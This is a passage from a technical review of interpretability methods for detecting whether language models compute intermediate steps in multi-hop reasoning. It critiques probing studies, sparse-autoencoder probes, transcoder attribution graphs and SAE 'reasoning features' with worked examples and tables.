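The linear probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time at one hop, but less than 65% of the time at two. At three hops, accuracy stayed at that level or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The MLP probe with two hidden layers also had its largest drop between one hop and two. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the decline is "not fully an artifact of the linear restriction".

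The decline persisted when the types were described before the moves instead of after them, when the actions were renamed, and when the game was presented as a business decision. It also appeared in versions of Qwen3 without the compression used to fit the larger models into memory.

### Signs that the models did not work out the type

The best support for their conclusion comes from asking the models directly. When Sobotka and colleagues added a question about the opponent's type to the prompt, the models' answers also became less accurate as the number of hops increased. A model uses all of its nonlinear layers to produce an answer, so a nonlinear code that those layers could read should have made the answers more accurate. But models don't report everything that their hidden states contain. On four of five other hidden facts in the study, the linear probe was more accurate than the model's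 answers.

Unlike the open models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type more accurately at two hops than at one. Both reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly, was less accurate at two hops. The two-hop prompt therefore contains enough information to identify the type, and a model that can write down intermediate steps can use it. This suggests that the open models can't fit the whole inference into the processing they do before their next move, although no single model was tested both with and without a scratchpad.

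### The compression figures and the input baseline

Sobotka and colleagues also measured description length, which they report as a compression ratio. A ratio of 1 means the hidden states don't reduce the number of bits needed to send the labels. The ratio peaked at 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for gpt-oss. With two equally common types, an uncompressed label takes one bit, so these ratios correspond to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.83 bits per label.

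All three figures are for the one-hop task, where the type's readability was not in doubt. They don't measure performance on the two- and three-hop tasks, where the probes failed. The figures may also be too high. They come from all 15 rounds of 500 games, and each game's prompt contains its own pair of probabilities. If the code put rounds of the same game in different blocks, a probe could have identified the game from that pair and output the type it had memorised.

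The input baseline was a linear predictor trained on the moves, the payoffs and the descriptions of the two types. It predicted the opponent's type no better than chance, while the linear probe on Llama's hidden states did better. The paper concludes that the model itself had transformed the raw information.

For the one-hop task this is reasonable, but the baseline could hardly have done anything else. Let f be the share of rounds in which the opponent played A, let p₁ and p₂ be the two stated probabilities, and let m be the dividing point between them. The second type is the better guess when

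$$(f-m)(p_2-p_1) > 0.$$

This is an exclusive-or. A high f points to the second type if p₂ is the larger probability and to the first type if p₁ is. A linear predictor that receives f, p₁ and p₂ separately therefore cannot use them to tell the two types apart, so a linear probe that succeeds on the hidden states must be reading something that already combines them.

An MLP probe can do that multiplication itself, so a linear baseline can't be used to judge it. The missing experiment is to train an MLP probe on the same raw information and the same number of games. If the probe learned the two-hop task easily from the raw information but not from the hidden states, then the hidden states either lack that information or hold it in a form that is hard to extract. If it failed on the raw information too, the task was too hard for a probe of that size with that much data.

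### How well could anyone do?

The tasks also differ in how much the moves reveal about the opponent, so the highest possible accuracy differs too. Sobotka and colleagues don't report this limit for the opponent's type, but it can be calculated for each of their example prompts. The table assumes that the two types are equally common and that the model has seen eight rounds, four of each colour in the two-hop game.

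| Task | Probability of playing A, by type | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 0.28 or 0.63 | 85% |
| Two hops | Blue: 0.50 or 0.80; red: 0.82 or 0.05 | 98% |
| Three hops | 0.51 or 0.70 | 72% |

These are single examples, and the ceiling varies from game to game, but it should generally be higher at two hops than at one. If the experimenters choose the probabilities at random, the two types will sometimes be almost identical, and then no observer can tell them apart. In the two-hop game this happens only if the types are similar in both colours. Sobotka and colleagues give the same explanation for why the models with scratchpads improved.

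So a lower ceiling doesn't explain the fall from one hop to two, and the raw scores understate that fall. A small decline or a plateau between two and three hops doesn't show that the models handled the third hop worse. In the example games, a probe with 65% accuracy at two hops would have recovered less than a third of the possible gain over guessing, while one with 60% at three hops would have recovered nearly half.

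The tasks differ in more than the number of hops, as Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge. The two-hop task adds a second frequency to estimate, and the three-hop task replaces probabilities with payoff tables that require algebra. A cleaner design would repeat the same kind of step, as in the studies that chained two, three or four facts about people.

### Would the MLP probe have found a nonlinear code?

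Sobotka and colleagues report no positive control for the probe with two hidden layers, and there are reasons to doubt that it had enough data.

The probes were trained on 2,600 games, 65% of the 4,000 collected. The hidden states have more entries than that in all three models (2,880 in gpt-oss, 5,120 in Qwen3 and 8,192 in Llama), so even a linear probe could overfit, and an MLP probe could overfit more easily.

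The choice of label may also make the opponent's type harder to decode. Whether an opponent counts as type one or type two depends on the order in which the prompt lists them. A model might instead represent whether the opponent is the one that plays A more often, which gives the type only when combined with the order. Black and white discs in Othello-GPT had the same problem, and Garg's MLP probe had trouble decoding them despite having more training examples. An MLP probe trained on 2,600 games could easily miss a similar combination.

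A researcher can test this with existing data. The one-hop games can be split into two groups by whether the first or second type plays A more often, and the two-hop games into four groups by applying the same rule to each colour. A linear probe trained within one group would no longer need to account for the listing order. Its accuracy should be compared with a baseline above 50%, though, because within a group the frequency of A alone gives some information about the type.

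The prompt may also give the model little reason to work out the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues left the payoffs out of the one- and two-hop probing experiments so that the models would have to rely on the stated probabilities. Without payoffs, a model can't use the opponent's type to determine which move earns more. The larger models still represented the type at one hop, but at two hops they may have skipped a longer calculation that did not affect their next move. Because the probe read only the last token, it would also have missed a type that the model had worked out earlier in the prompt and not carried forward.

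The results suggest that these models did not work out the type at two hops. Most of the evidence comes from the models' own answers, and the MLP probe adds less than it seems to.

### Good moves when the type is hard to read

Sobotka and colleagues also measured how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type. For this test, they included payoffs in all three versions. The rate fell from one hop to two, as probe accuracy had. At three hops it rose sharply, to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3, although probe accuracy was lowest there.

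One proposed explanation is that at three hops the models choose directly from the past moves and the payoffs, without representing the type. This is possible because, if the same action is best against both types, the model doesn't need to tell them apart. In that case, a probe's failure to find the type wouldn't indicate a flaw in the model's play.

But the 94% figure may be less impressive than it looks. In the example three-hop game, an opponent of the first type plays A about 51% of the time because this makes the model's two actions equally good. Each earns 6.37 points on average, so either is a best response. The same holds for any zero-sum game of this size in which the opponent's equilibrium strategy mixes both actions. The model's choice can be clearly right or wrong only when the opponent's equilibrium strategy is to play one action every time. How much of the 94% comes from ties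 depends on how many games had a mixed strategy like this and how the scoring treated them.

The result shows that good moves are poor evidence that the model worked out the type, at least in games like these. It doesn't establish that the models play well without knowing the type.

### Answers that an MLP probe recovered

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), an MLP probe recovered answers that simpler methods missed. Most of the paper's tasks need only one step, such as naming a country's capital, a word's first letter or an object's category. The results are still useful for multi-step work because they show how to interpret a gain from an MLP probe and what can go wrong.

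Nadaf studied function vectors, which often make a model do a task without worked examples when added to a hidden state. He made each vector by averaging the model's hidden states on prompts with examples of the task, doing the same for prompts without them, and taking the difference. He tested 12 tasks on six models. In ten of the 72 combinations, the vector worked, but the logit lens could not find the correct answer at any layer when the model ran without the vector.

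He then trained an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units on the same unsteered hidden states. The training and test sets shared no inputs, so no country in the test set appeared in training. As a control, he trained an identical probe on shuffled answers. The table gives the share of prompts where the start of the correct answer was among the decoder's top ten predictions, and the accuracy of the steered model.

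| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, category | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | 0.40 |
| Llama instruct, first letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | 0.96 |
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | 1.00 |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.54 |
| Llama base, first letter | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.46 |
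| Llama base, object colour | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | 0.48 |
| Gemma instruct, object colour | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | 0.90 |
| Mistral instruct, object colour | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | 0.88 |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.44 |

Nadaf counts an answer as recovered if the MLP probe scores at least 0.10 and beats the control by at least 0.05. The first five rows meet both thresholds. He concludes that the information was encoded nonlinearly in those five cases, and that none of the decoders he tried could recover it in the other five.

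The conclusion about nonlinear encoding goes too far because his decoders did not include a linear probe trained on the correct answers. The logit lens is linear apart from a normalisation step, but the model's output layer fixes its directions. He also tried a version that first rescales and shifts each entry of the hidden state, but neither version learns from the answers. The MLP probe differs from both by being nonlinear and by learning from the answers. A trained linear probe might have found the first letter in Gemma just as well, in a direction that the output layer doesn't use.

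Some of the gains were also measured on very few inputs. The capitals task has 90 countries, 18 of them in the test set, so the Mistral score of 0.118 is equivalent to getting about two countries right across all eight wordings of the question. Each score is the best of 16 or 21 layers, with no separate data for choosing the layer.

The control mattered most for object colour, where it scored even higher than the MLP probe. The probe put the right colour in its top ten for 82% to 88% of prompts on all six models, which would have looked like a clear success without the control. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that lists the common colours regardless of the object will nearly always include the right one.

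For the same reason, the colour results can't show that the information is missing. There are only eight colours, so when ten guesses are allowed, a probe that reads the colour perfectly can't score much better than one that reads nothing. Scoring only the top guess could have distinguished the two. The experiment was therefore uninformative for three of the five "invisible" answers, which are colours.

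The synonym result has a different problem. Nearly every word has its own synonym, so most of the correct answers in the test set never appeared as answers in training, and the probe could not predict them. The past-tense task on Mistral shows how serious this is, because the MLP probe scored zero even though the logit lens found the right past tense for every verb. The tasks where the MLP probe did well, such as categories and first letters, are those where many inputs share an answer. Of the five failures, only the first-letter task in the Llama base model is therefore reasonably informative, and there the probe barely beat its control.

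A vector can make a model give an answer that no decoder finds. One possible reason is that the decoders read the model before steering, when it may not have been doing the task at all. When Nadaf added the vector for object colour to Mistral instruct, the share of answers the logit lens could read rose from 0.012 to 0.918. The Llama and Gemma models showed almost no such change on the tasks in the table, so it is still unclear where they carry the answer.

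The same caution applies to multi-step questions. If steering makes a model name Shakira's country, that shows the model can work out the country, but it may not have done so on the unsteered prompt. A probe on the unsteered prompt tests whether it did.

### Gains from using more layers

Giving probes more of the model's activity can also improve them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) uses an MLP probe to predict which steps in a chain of thought matter for the answer. It studies five reasoning models on mathematics problems they usually get wrong without reasoning.

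A step counted as important if the model needed it. The researchers first used gradients to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones, and discarded those with little influence. They then tried removing the remaining steps one at a time, leaving a step out only if the model still reached the right answer in at least four of five attempts and the shortened reasoning remained plausible to the model. On average, between 18% and 31% of the steps remained.

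The probe had one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was the hidden state at every layer, averaged over a step's tokens and concatenated across layers. It distinguished important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Hidden states aren't affected by later tokens, so the probe could do this before the model had written the steps that depend on the current one. The score covers only the clearer cases, because Nikankin and colleagues excluded steps that passed the influence test but turned out to be removable.

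Probes trained on individual layers all had similar accuracy, and none matched the probe that received every layer. The extra accuracy can't come from nonlinearity alone, because an MLP probe on one layer is nonlinear too.

Giving a linear probe more layers could help because it can subtract the hidden state before a layer from the state after it, which gives exactly what that layer added. If a later layer cancels what an earlier one added, no probe on the final state can recover it, however flexible, but a linear probe on all layers can still read it.

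However, combining all the layers makes the probe's input much larger. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the study has 28 layers and 3,584 entries per hidden state. Concatenating one hidden state from each layer gives about 100,000 numbers, and connecting these to 128 hidden units takes nearly 13 million weights.

Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model received a step without the problem and the reasoning before it. Classifiers of the same design did worse when given word counts or sentence embeddings as input, and so did ModernBERT, a smaller language model that Nikankin and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each step from the text, without training on the labels, and was right at most 60% of the time.

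They interpret this as the models having an internal notion of importance that isn't visible in the text. But they also found that when a different reasoning model was given the same text, a probe on that model's hidden states predicted the original model's important steps about as well. The signal therefore doesn't depend on information found only inside the model that wrote the reasoning. A more modest explanation may be that any capable model extracts useful features from the text, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled steps learns to use them.

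An MLP probe on all layers differs from a linear probe on one layer in both the nonlinearity and the input. Four probes separate the two effects:

| | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | Starting point | Adds information from other layers |
| **MLP probe** | Adds nonlinearity | Adds both |

Each column shows the nonlinear gain with the input held fixed, and each row shows the gain from extra layers. The gain from pooling over tokens also needs to be measured separately, since pooling can raise accuracy, as it did for the attention probe on DeepSeek-R1. In the two-hop games, Sobotka and colleagues read one layer at the last token, so a linear probe that reads all layers or pools over the earlier moves would be an easier next test than a larger MLP probe.

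## Using a sparse autoencoder in place of a trained nonlinear probe

An MLP probe learns its nonlinear layer from the labels, so it can end up doing the reasoning itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a nonlinear layer trained without the labels. The researcher trains an SAE on hidden states from general text, or downloads one, then freezes it and trains a linear probe on its feature activations z. The encoder serves as the hidden layer of an MLP probe, and the labels affect only the weights after it. The probe's ability to read a nonlinear code depends on which features the SAE has learned.

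### Two dictionaries for the same four points

In the four-point exclusive-or problem, the hidden state holds two judgements, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product. An SAE with four features can reconstruct these points perfectly in two ways.

The sparse autoencoder can learn one feature for each value of each judgement, with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each point activates two of these features. The feature for x₁ = +1 has activation (1 + x₁)/2 on these points, and the other three follow the same pattern. A linear probe on the features is therefore also a linear probe on x₁ and x₂, so it still gets at most three of the four points right.

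The autoencoder can instead learn one feature for each corner, with directions such as (1, 1)/√2. Each point then activates only its own corner's feature. The probe reads the label by adding the activations of the features for the two corners where the judgements agree.

| Dictionary | Features | Active per point | Total activation | Can a linear probe read the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgements | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |
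| Corners | 4 | 1 | 1.41 | Yes |

The SAE loss given earlier penalises total activation, so it favours the corners here. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If that number is two, it does not favour the corners.

With more judgements, the corners soon become too numerous. For k judgements, the single-judgement dictionary needs 2k features and the corner dictionary needs 2ᵏ.

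| Judgements | Single: features | Single: total activation | Corners: features | Corners: total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.5 |

An SAE can also group the judgements into pairs and learn one feature for each of the four combinations of values in a pair. This takes 2k features, no more than the single-judgement dictionary, and lowers the total activation by 29%. A linear probe can then read the exclusive-or of two judgements only if they share a pair. Four independent judgements can be paired in three ways with the same loss, so which exclusive-ors the probe can read depends on chance.

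Most concepts are absent from real text most of the time, and a separate SAE feature for a combination of concepts is useful only if that combination is common. "Shakira" together with "capital of the country of birth" is very rare in general text, so an SAE is unlikely to have a feature for it. An MLP probe trained on such questions can easily learn the combination. The SAE is therefore less likely than the probe to memorise the composition, but also less likely to detect it if the model encodes it nonlinearly.

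A linear probe on sparse autoencoder features can read an answer that the model has not computed, even though the autoencoder was trained without labels. In the four-point example, the corner dictionary combines the judgements, so a linear probe on its features would read the answer perfectly even though the model does not combine them. A probe on 100,000 features can also memorise a few thousand questions, so it still needs the train/test splits and ingredient baselines described for MLP probes.

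### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE can also lose information that a linear probe on the hidden state would have found. Let w be the direction that such a probe uses. Because the decoder is linear, the probe's score splits into

$$w\cdot h = (W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}w)\cdot z \;+\; w\cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} \;+\; w\cdot(h-\hat{h}).$$

A linear probe on z can reproduce the first two terms exactly, so it can miss only the last term, which is the part of the signal in the reconstruction error.

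That part may be large for a particular target even if the SAE reconstructs well overall. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 entries. One SAE with about 160 active features per token explained 85% of the variance. The missing 15% equals the variance of about 350 average directions, and an intermediate result may occupy only a few. The loss rewards the SAE for reconstructing variance whether or not later layers use it, so the SAE tends to drop faint signals first.

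If a probe trained on the reconstruction error h − ĥ can decode the country but a probe trained on the latents z can't, the SAE has discarded the country.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison between SAE probes and ordinary ones. They collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence entails another. Their probes used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

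The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines used the raw hidden state and were logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and an MLP.

| Regime | What they varied |
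|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced classes, up to 1,024 training examples |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples, in 19 steps |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped, in 11 steps |
| Shifted test data | 8 tasks with 300 altered test examples each, for instance in another language |

On average across the tasks, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in every regime. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding SAE probes to the baselines would improve results if they chose the best method for each task on validation data. Under standard conditions, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, again with no average gain.

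In one failure on shifted data, a single SAE feature used to detect the phrase "living room" scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. The score fell because the feature did not respond to the French words at all.

These results are strong evidence against using SAE probes as a general replacement for linear ones. They are weaker evidence about multi-step reasoning, because most of the tasks involve a single concept and Kantamneni and colleagues gathered them for linear probing. A more relevant test would keep only the tasks on which an MLP probe clearly beats a linear one, and measure how much of that gain an SAE probe recovers.

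Their way of choosing features would also need to change for such a test. In the four-point example, every single-judgement feature has the same average activation in both classes, so this method would rank them all last. It would find corner features, but there may be too many to use. Ten judgements, for example, could have 1,024 corner features. If the label were whether an odd number of the judgements are positive, a probe limited to 128 features could answer only an eighth of the cases and would have to guess the rest, for an accuracy of about 56%.

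Pooling over tokens changed the comparison more than the choice of SAE did. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they received each feature's maximum over the whole prompt while the baselines still read one token. It fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added an attention probe, like the one used on DeepSeek-R1, to the baselines. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from giving the SAE probes more tokens.

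Some other studies have found that SAE features do better than hidden states. One of them, by Gallifant and colleagues, compared SAE features with a baseline that used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and tasks.

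### Concepts stored linearly that no linear probe can read

There is still an argument that sparse methods should help. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a linear probe can fail to read some concepts even when the model stores every concept as a direction. Under superposition, a probe for one concept also picks up interference from the others.

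Barin-Pacela and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to estimate how many dimensions linear and nonlinear methods need. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical hidden state has about 4,000. Both estimates come from formulas with unknown constants, which they in effect set to one, so the exact numbers mean little. The estimates are also for recovering all the concepts at once, while a probe needs to recover only one. But the gap gives another possible reason for a linear probe to fail, besides the exclusive-or and the circular codes.

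The problem is worst for new combinations of concepts. In the smallest example, three concepts share two dimensions. The training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. A linear probe for concept 1 can do well in training by relying on whatever distinguishes these two pairs, then fail on the unseen pair of 1 and 3. A probe could fail the same way on multi-step questions that pair a known person with a known relation for the first time.

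SAEs failed on the new combinations as well. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, an iterative search that finds the best sparse code for each hidden state separately. FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations when it used the true dictionary, for 50 to 10,000 concepts. It hardly helped when it used the SAE's own dictionary, so the main fault was in the directions that the SAE had learned.

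They then learned dictionaries with DL-FISTA, a classical method that alternates between finding the codes and improving the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it beat a linear probe on new combinations, 0.92 to 0.83, but with many more concepts it did worse than the probe. They also compared the methods on eight text classification datasets from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The table gives the average accuracy of a logistic probe on each kind of input.

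| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The gains over the hidden state are below 0.2 percentage points. The datasets also contain no new combinations of known concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public natural-language benchmark contains them. Their explanation of why SAEs fail therefore rests on artificial data.

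*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial hidden states whose true features are known, shows a similar gap. Logistic regression on the hidden states detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Each target is a single direction, which is the easiest case for a linear probe but also the case SAEs are designed for.

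### Random dictionaries and random networks

Even if an SAE probe beats a linear probe, the SAE's learned features may not be the reason, because a random nonlinear layer can also help. In the four-point example, a dozen ReLU units with random weights will almost certainly make the exclusive-or linearly readable. A real hidden state has thousands of entries and only a few relevant directions, so a random layer would need many more units, but SAEs have tens of thousands.

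Korznikov and colleagues tested how much an SAE's learned weights matter. They froze the encoder weights at their random starting values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. They then tried to detect concepts such as a writer's profession or the sentiment of a review from the single best feature. With about 225 active features, the SAE with the random encoder was right 65% of the time and the fully trained SAE 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. An SAE with random decoder directions and a trained encoder also reached 70%. Korznikov and colleagues explain that in a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will line up with a concept by chance.

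Their test used one feature at a time, and a probe on many features might separate trained from random SAEs better. A fair control for any SAE probe is therefore the same linear probe on a frozen random layer with the same width and sparsity. Only the gain over that control is evidence that the SAE's learned dictionary matters.

An SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the right dictionary. On artificial data with 3,200 true features, about 20 of them active at a time, one popular type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the features. TopK SAEs found nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK SAEs found 43% of the features and the other three types found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. SAEs may therefore miss the intermediate results in multi-step questions, which are often rare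 names.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and they scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models. A feature with a clear description may therefore reflect only the input text, rather than anything the model learned to compute.

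In the random networks, however, features mostly responded to one token or a few at every layer, while in the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An SAE on a random network might well have a feature for the token "Shakira" but is unlikely to have one for Colombia that is active on the names of many Colombians. Heap and colleagues did not train probes for such targets, so a researcher who finds an apparent Colombia feature would have to run the random-network control. As with MLP probes, the random copy should keep the trained embeddings.

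SAEs also vary from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared 30% of their features. An SAE probe may therefore fail because of the features that particular SAE happened to learn. Repeating the probe on several SAEs guards against this, provided that the researcher uses validation data to choose among them.

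### SAEs for whole reasoning steps

An ordinary SAE encodes one token at a time, but a step in a written chain of thought spans many tokens. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an SAE that represents each step as a single sparse vector. The encoder is a language model, initialised from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, that takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step as input. A ReLU layer turns the encoder's last hidden state into the sparse vector. The decoder, also a language model, is trained to generate the current step from the sparse vector and the earlier text. Since the decoder already has the earlier text, the sparse vector needs to encode only what the current step adds.

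Yang and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each step was correct. The table compares their features with the encoder's last hidden state (the dense vector) and with ordinary SAE features, which a transformer combined over the tokens of the step.

| Input to the probe | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Token-level SAE features, combined | 74.4% | 86.9% |
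| Dense vector, Qwen | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Step-level features, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| Dense vector, Llama | 73.4% | 79.1% |
| Step-level features, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% |

The step-level features beat the dense vectors on both sets of mathematics problems, but beat the token-level SAE only on GSM8K. In several places, Yang and colleagues describe their probes as linear, but the method section specifies a three-layer MLP. The results therefore don't show that the sparse features made correctness linearly readable.

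The sparse vector is computed from the dense one, so it can't contain more information. The gain of six to eight percentage points means only that the probe learned the task more easily from the sparse vector.

Yang and colleagues take their features from an encoder trained to summarise each finished step, not from the hidden states of the model that wrote it. Their experiment therefore can't establish their further conclusion that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. The near-perfect prediction of a step's length and first word is also explained by the training setup, since the encoder's input includes both and the decoder needs them to rebuild the step.

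Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an SAE with 2,048 features on hidden states from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, taken at the line breaks between reasoning steps. They looked for features that correspond to behaviours such as checking earlier work or changing approach, not to intermediate results. For a question like Shakira's, a researcher could take hidden states at the same line breaks but would need labels for the result of each step.

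### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known case of a dictionary method finding an intermediate result comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identified the state as Texas.

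Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder learns to reproduce what the model's MLP blocks compute from a hidden state, rather than the hidden state itself, as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains. Theirs had 30 million features across all layers. They replaced the MLP blocks with the transcoder, kept the model's own attention patterns for the prompt, and added error terms to make up the remaining difference. They could then draw a graph of how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

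In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by suppressing groups of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

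Both an MLP probe and a transcoder can represent the step that combines Texas with "capital" using a unit that becomes active only when both inputs are present. The transcoder has an advantage because it is trained to reproduce the model's own computation, rather than to predict a label. It could still compute the same output differently from the model, so the graph needs checking with interventions.

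Lindsey and colleagues report no linear probe for the state in this example, but one would probably have found Texas. An active transcoder feature for Texas adds a fixed direction to the output of the MLP blocks, which the model adds to the hidden state. A linear probe can read that direction unless other features obscure it. Linear methods also usually work when the answer is only one hop away and the pair is common in text, as with Dallas and Texas. To test this directly, one could train a linear probe on other cities and their states, at the tokens and layers where the Texas features were active, and apply it to Dallas.

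The example is therefore good evidence that a model can compute an intermediate result without writing it down, but it is not good evidence that dictionary methods can read results that linear probes miss. The transcoder did find Texas without anyone choosing "state" as a label in advance, and it connected Texas to the steps before and after.

Attribution graphs do not reliably reveal the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. In tests of whether the model plans its rhymes, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned the rhyme or the transcoder lacked the right features. Similarly, if an attribution graph had no feature for Texas, it would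 be unclear whether the model had skipped that step or the transcoder had missed it.

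## Checking whether an SAE feature follows the reasoning or its wording

A researcher can look for individual SAE features that are active while the model reasons, instead of training a probe on the features. In many papers, researchers found these "reasoning features" by comparing reasoning text with other text. But chains of thought also often contain words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that only detects those words will look like a reasoning feature.

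### Selection by contrast

The usual method starts with a collection of written reasoning and a collection of ordinary text. The researcher runs the model and the SAE on both, records each feature's highest activation in every passage, and ranks the features by how much these values differ between the collections. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

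$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{other}}}{s_i}.$$

A feature that detects a single word can get a very high d. Suppose a feature activates at 1 on "therefore" and 0 on everything else, and the word appears in half of the reasoning passages and 5% of the others. Its d is about 1.17. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features from six language models, and the average d of the top 100 never exceeded 1.04, so the "therefore" detector would have been among the best candidates.

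Comparing types of text has the same weakness when the measure combines many features. In *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal CoT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation*, Zhao, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2025) grouped tokens by their SAE features and counted how often one group followed another in a set of worked mathematics problems. They then scored new text by how common its transitions were in that set. For one model with two billion parameters, school mathematics problems scored 74 per token and Wikipedia scored 5. They conclude that the score is sensitive to reasoning patterns, but mathematics problems also share digits and symbols with the original set, which could produce the same gap.

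### Why sparse coding may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues argue that the pressure for sparsity makes SAEs prefer such cues. They model a hidden state during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is spread evenly over k − 1 directions, all perpendicular to v₁ and to each other. Its expected squared length is 1, so the spread-out part has an energy (expected squared length) of b².

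They assume the SAE already has a perfect dictionary W, with one column for each of the k directions, and look for the code z that minimises the SAE loss given earlier. In that loss, Wz is the reconstruction and λ is the weight on total activation.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the solution treats each one separately. It moves every coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2, and coordinates smaller than λ/2 become exactly zero. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. For the other entries of z, Ma and colleagues prove that

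$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{2:k}\|_2^2 \;\leq\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

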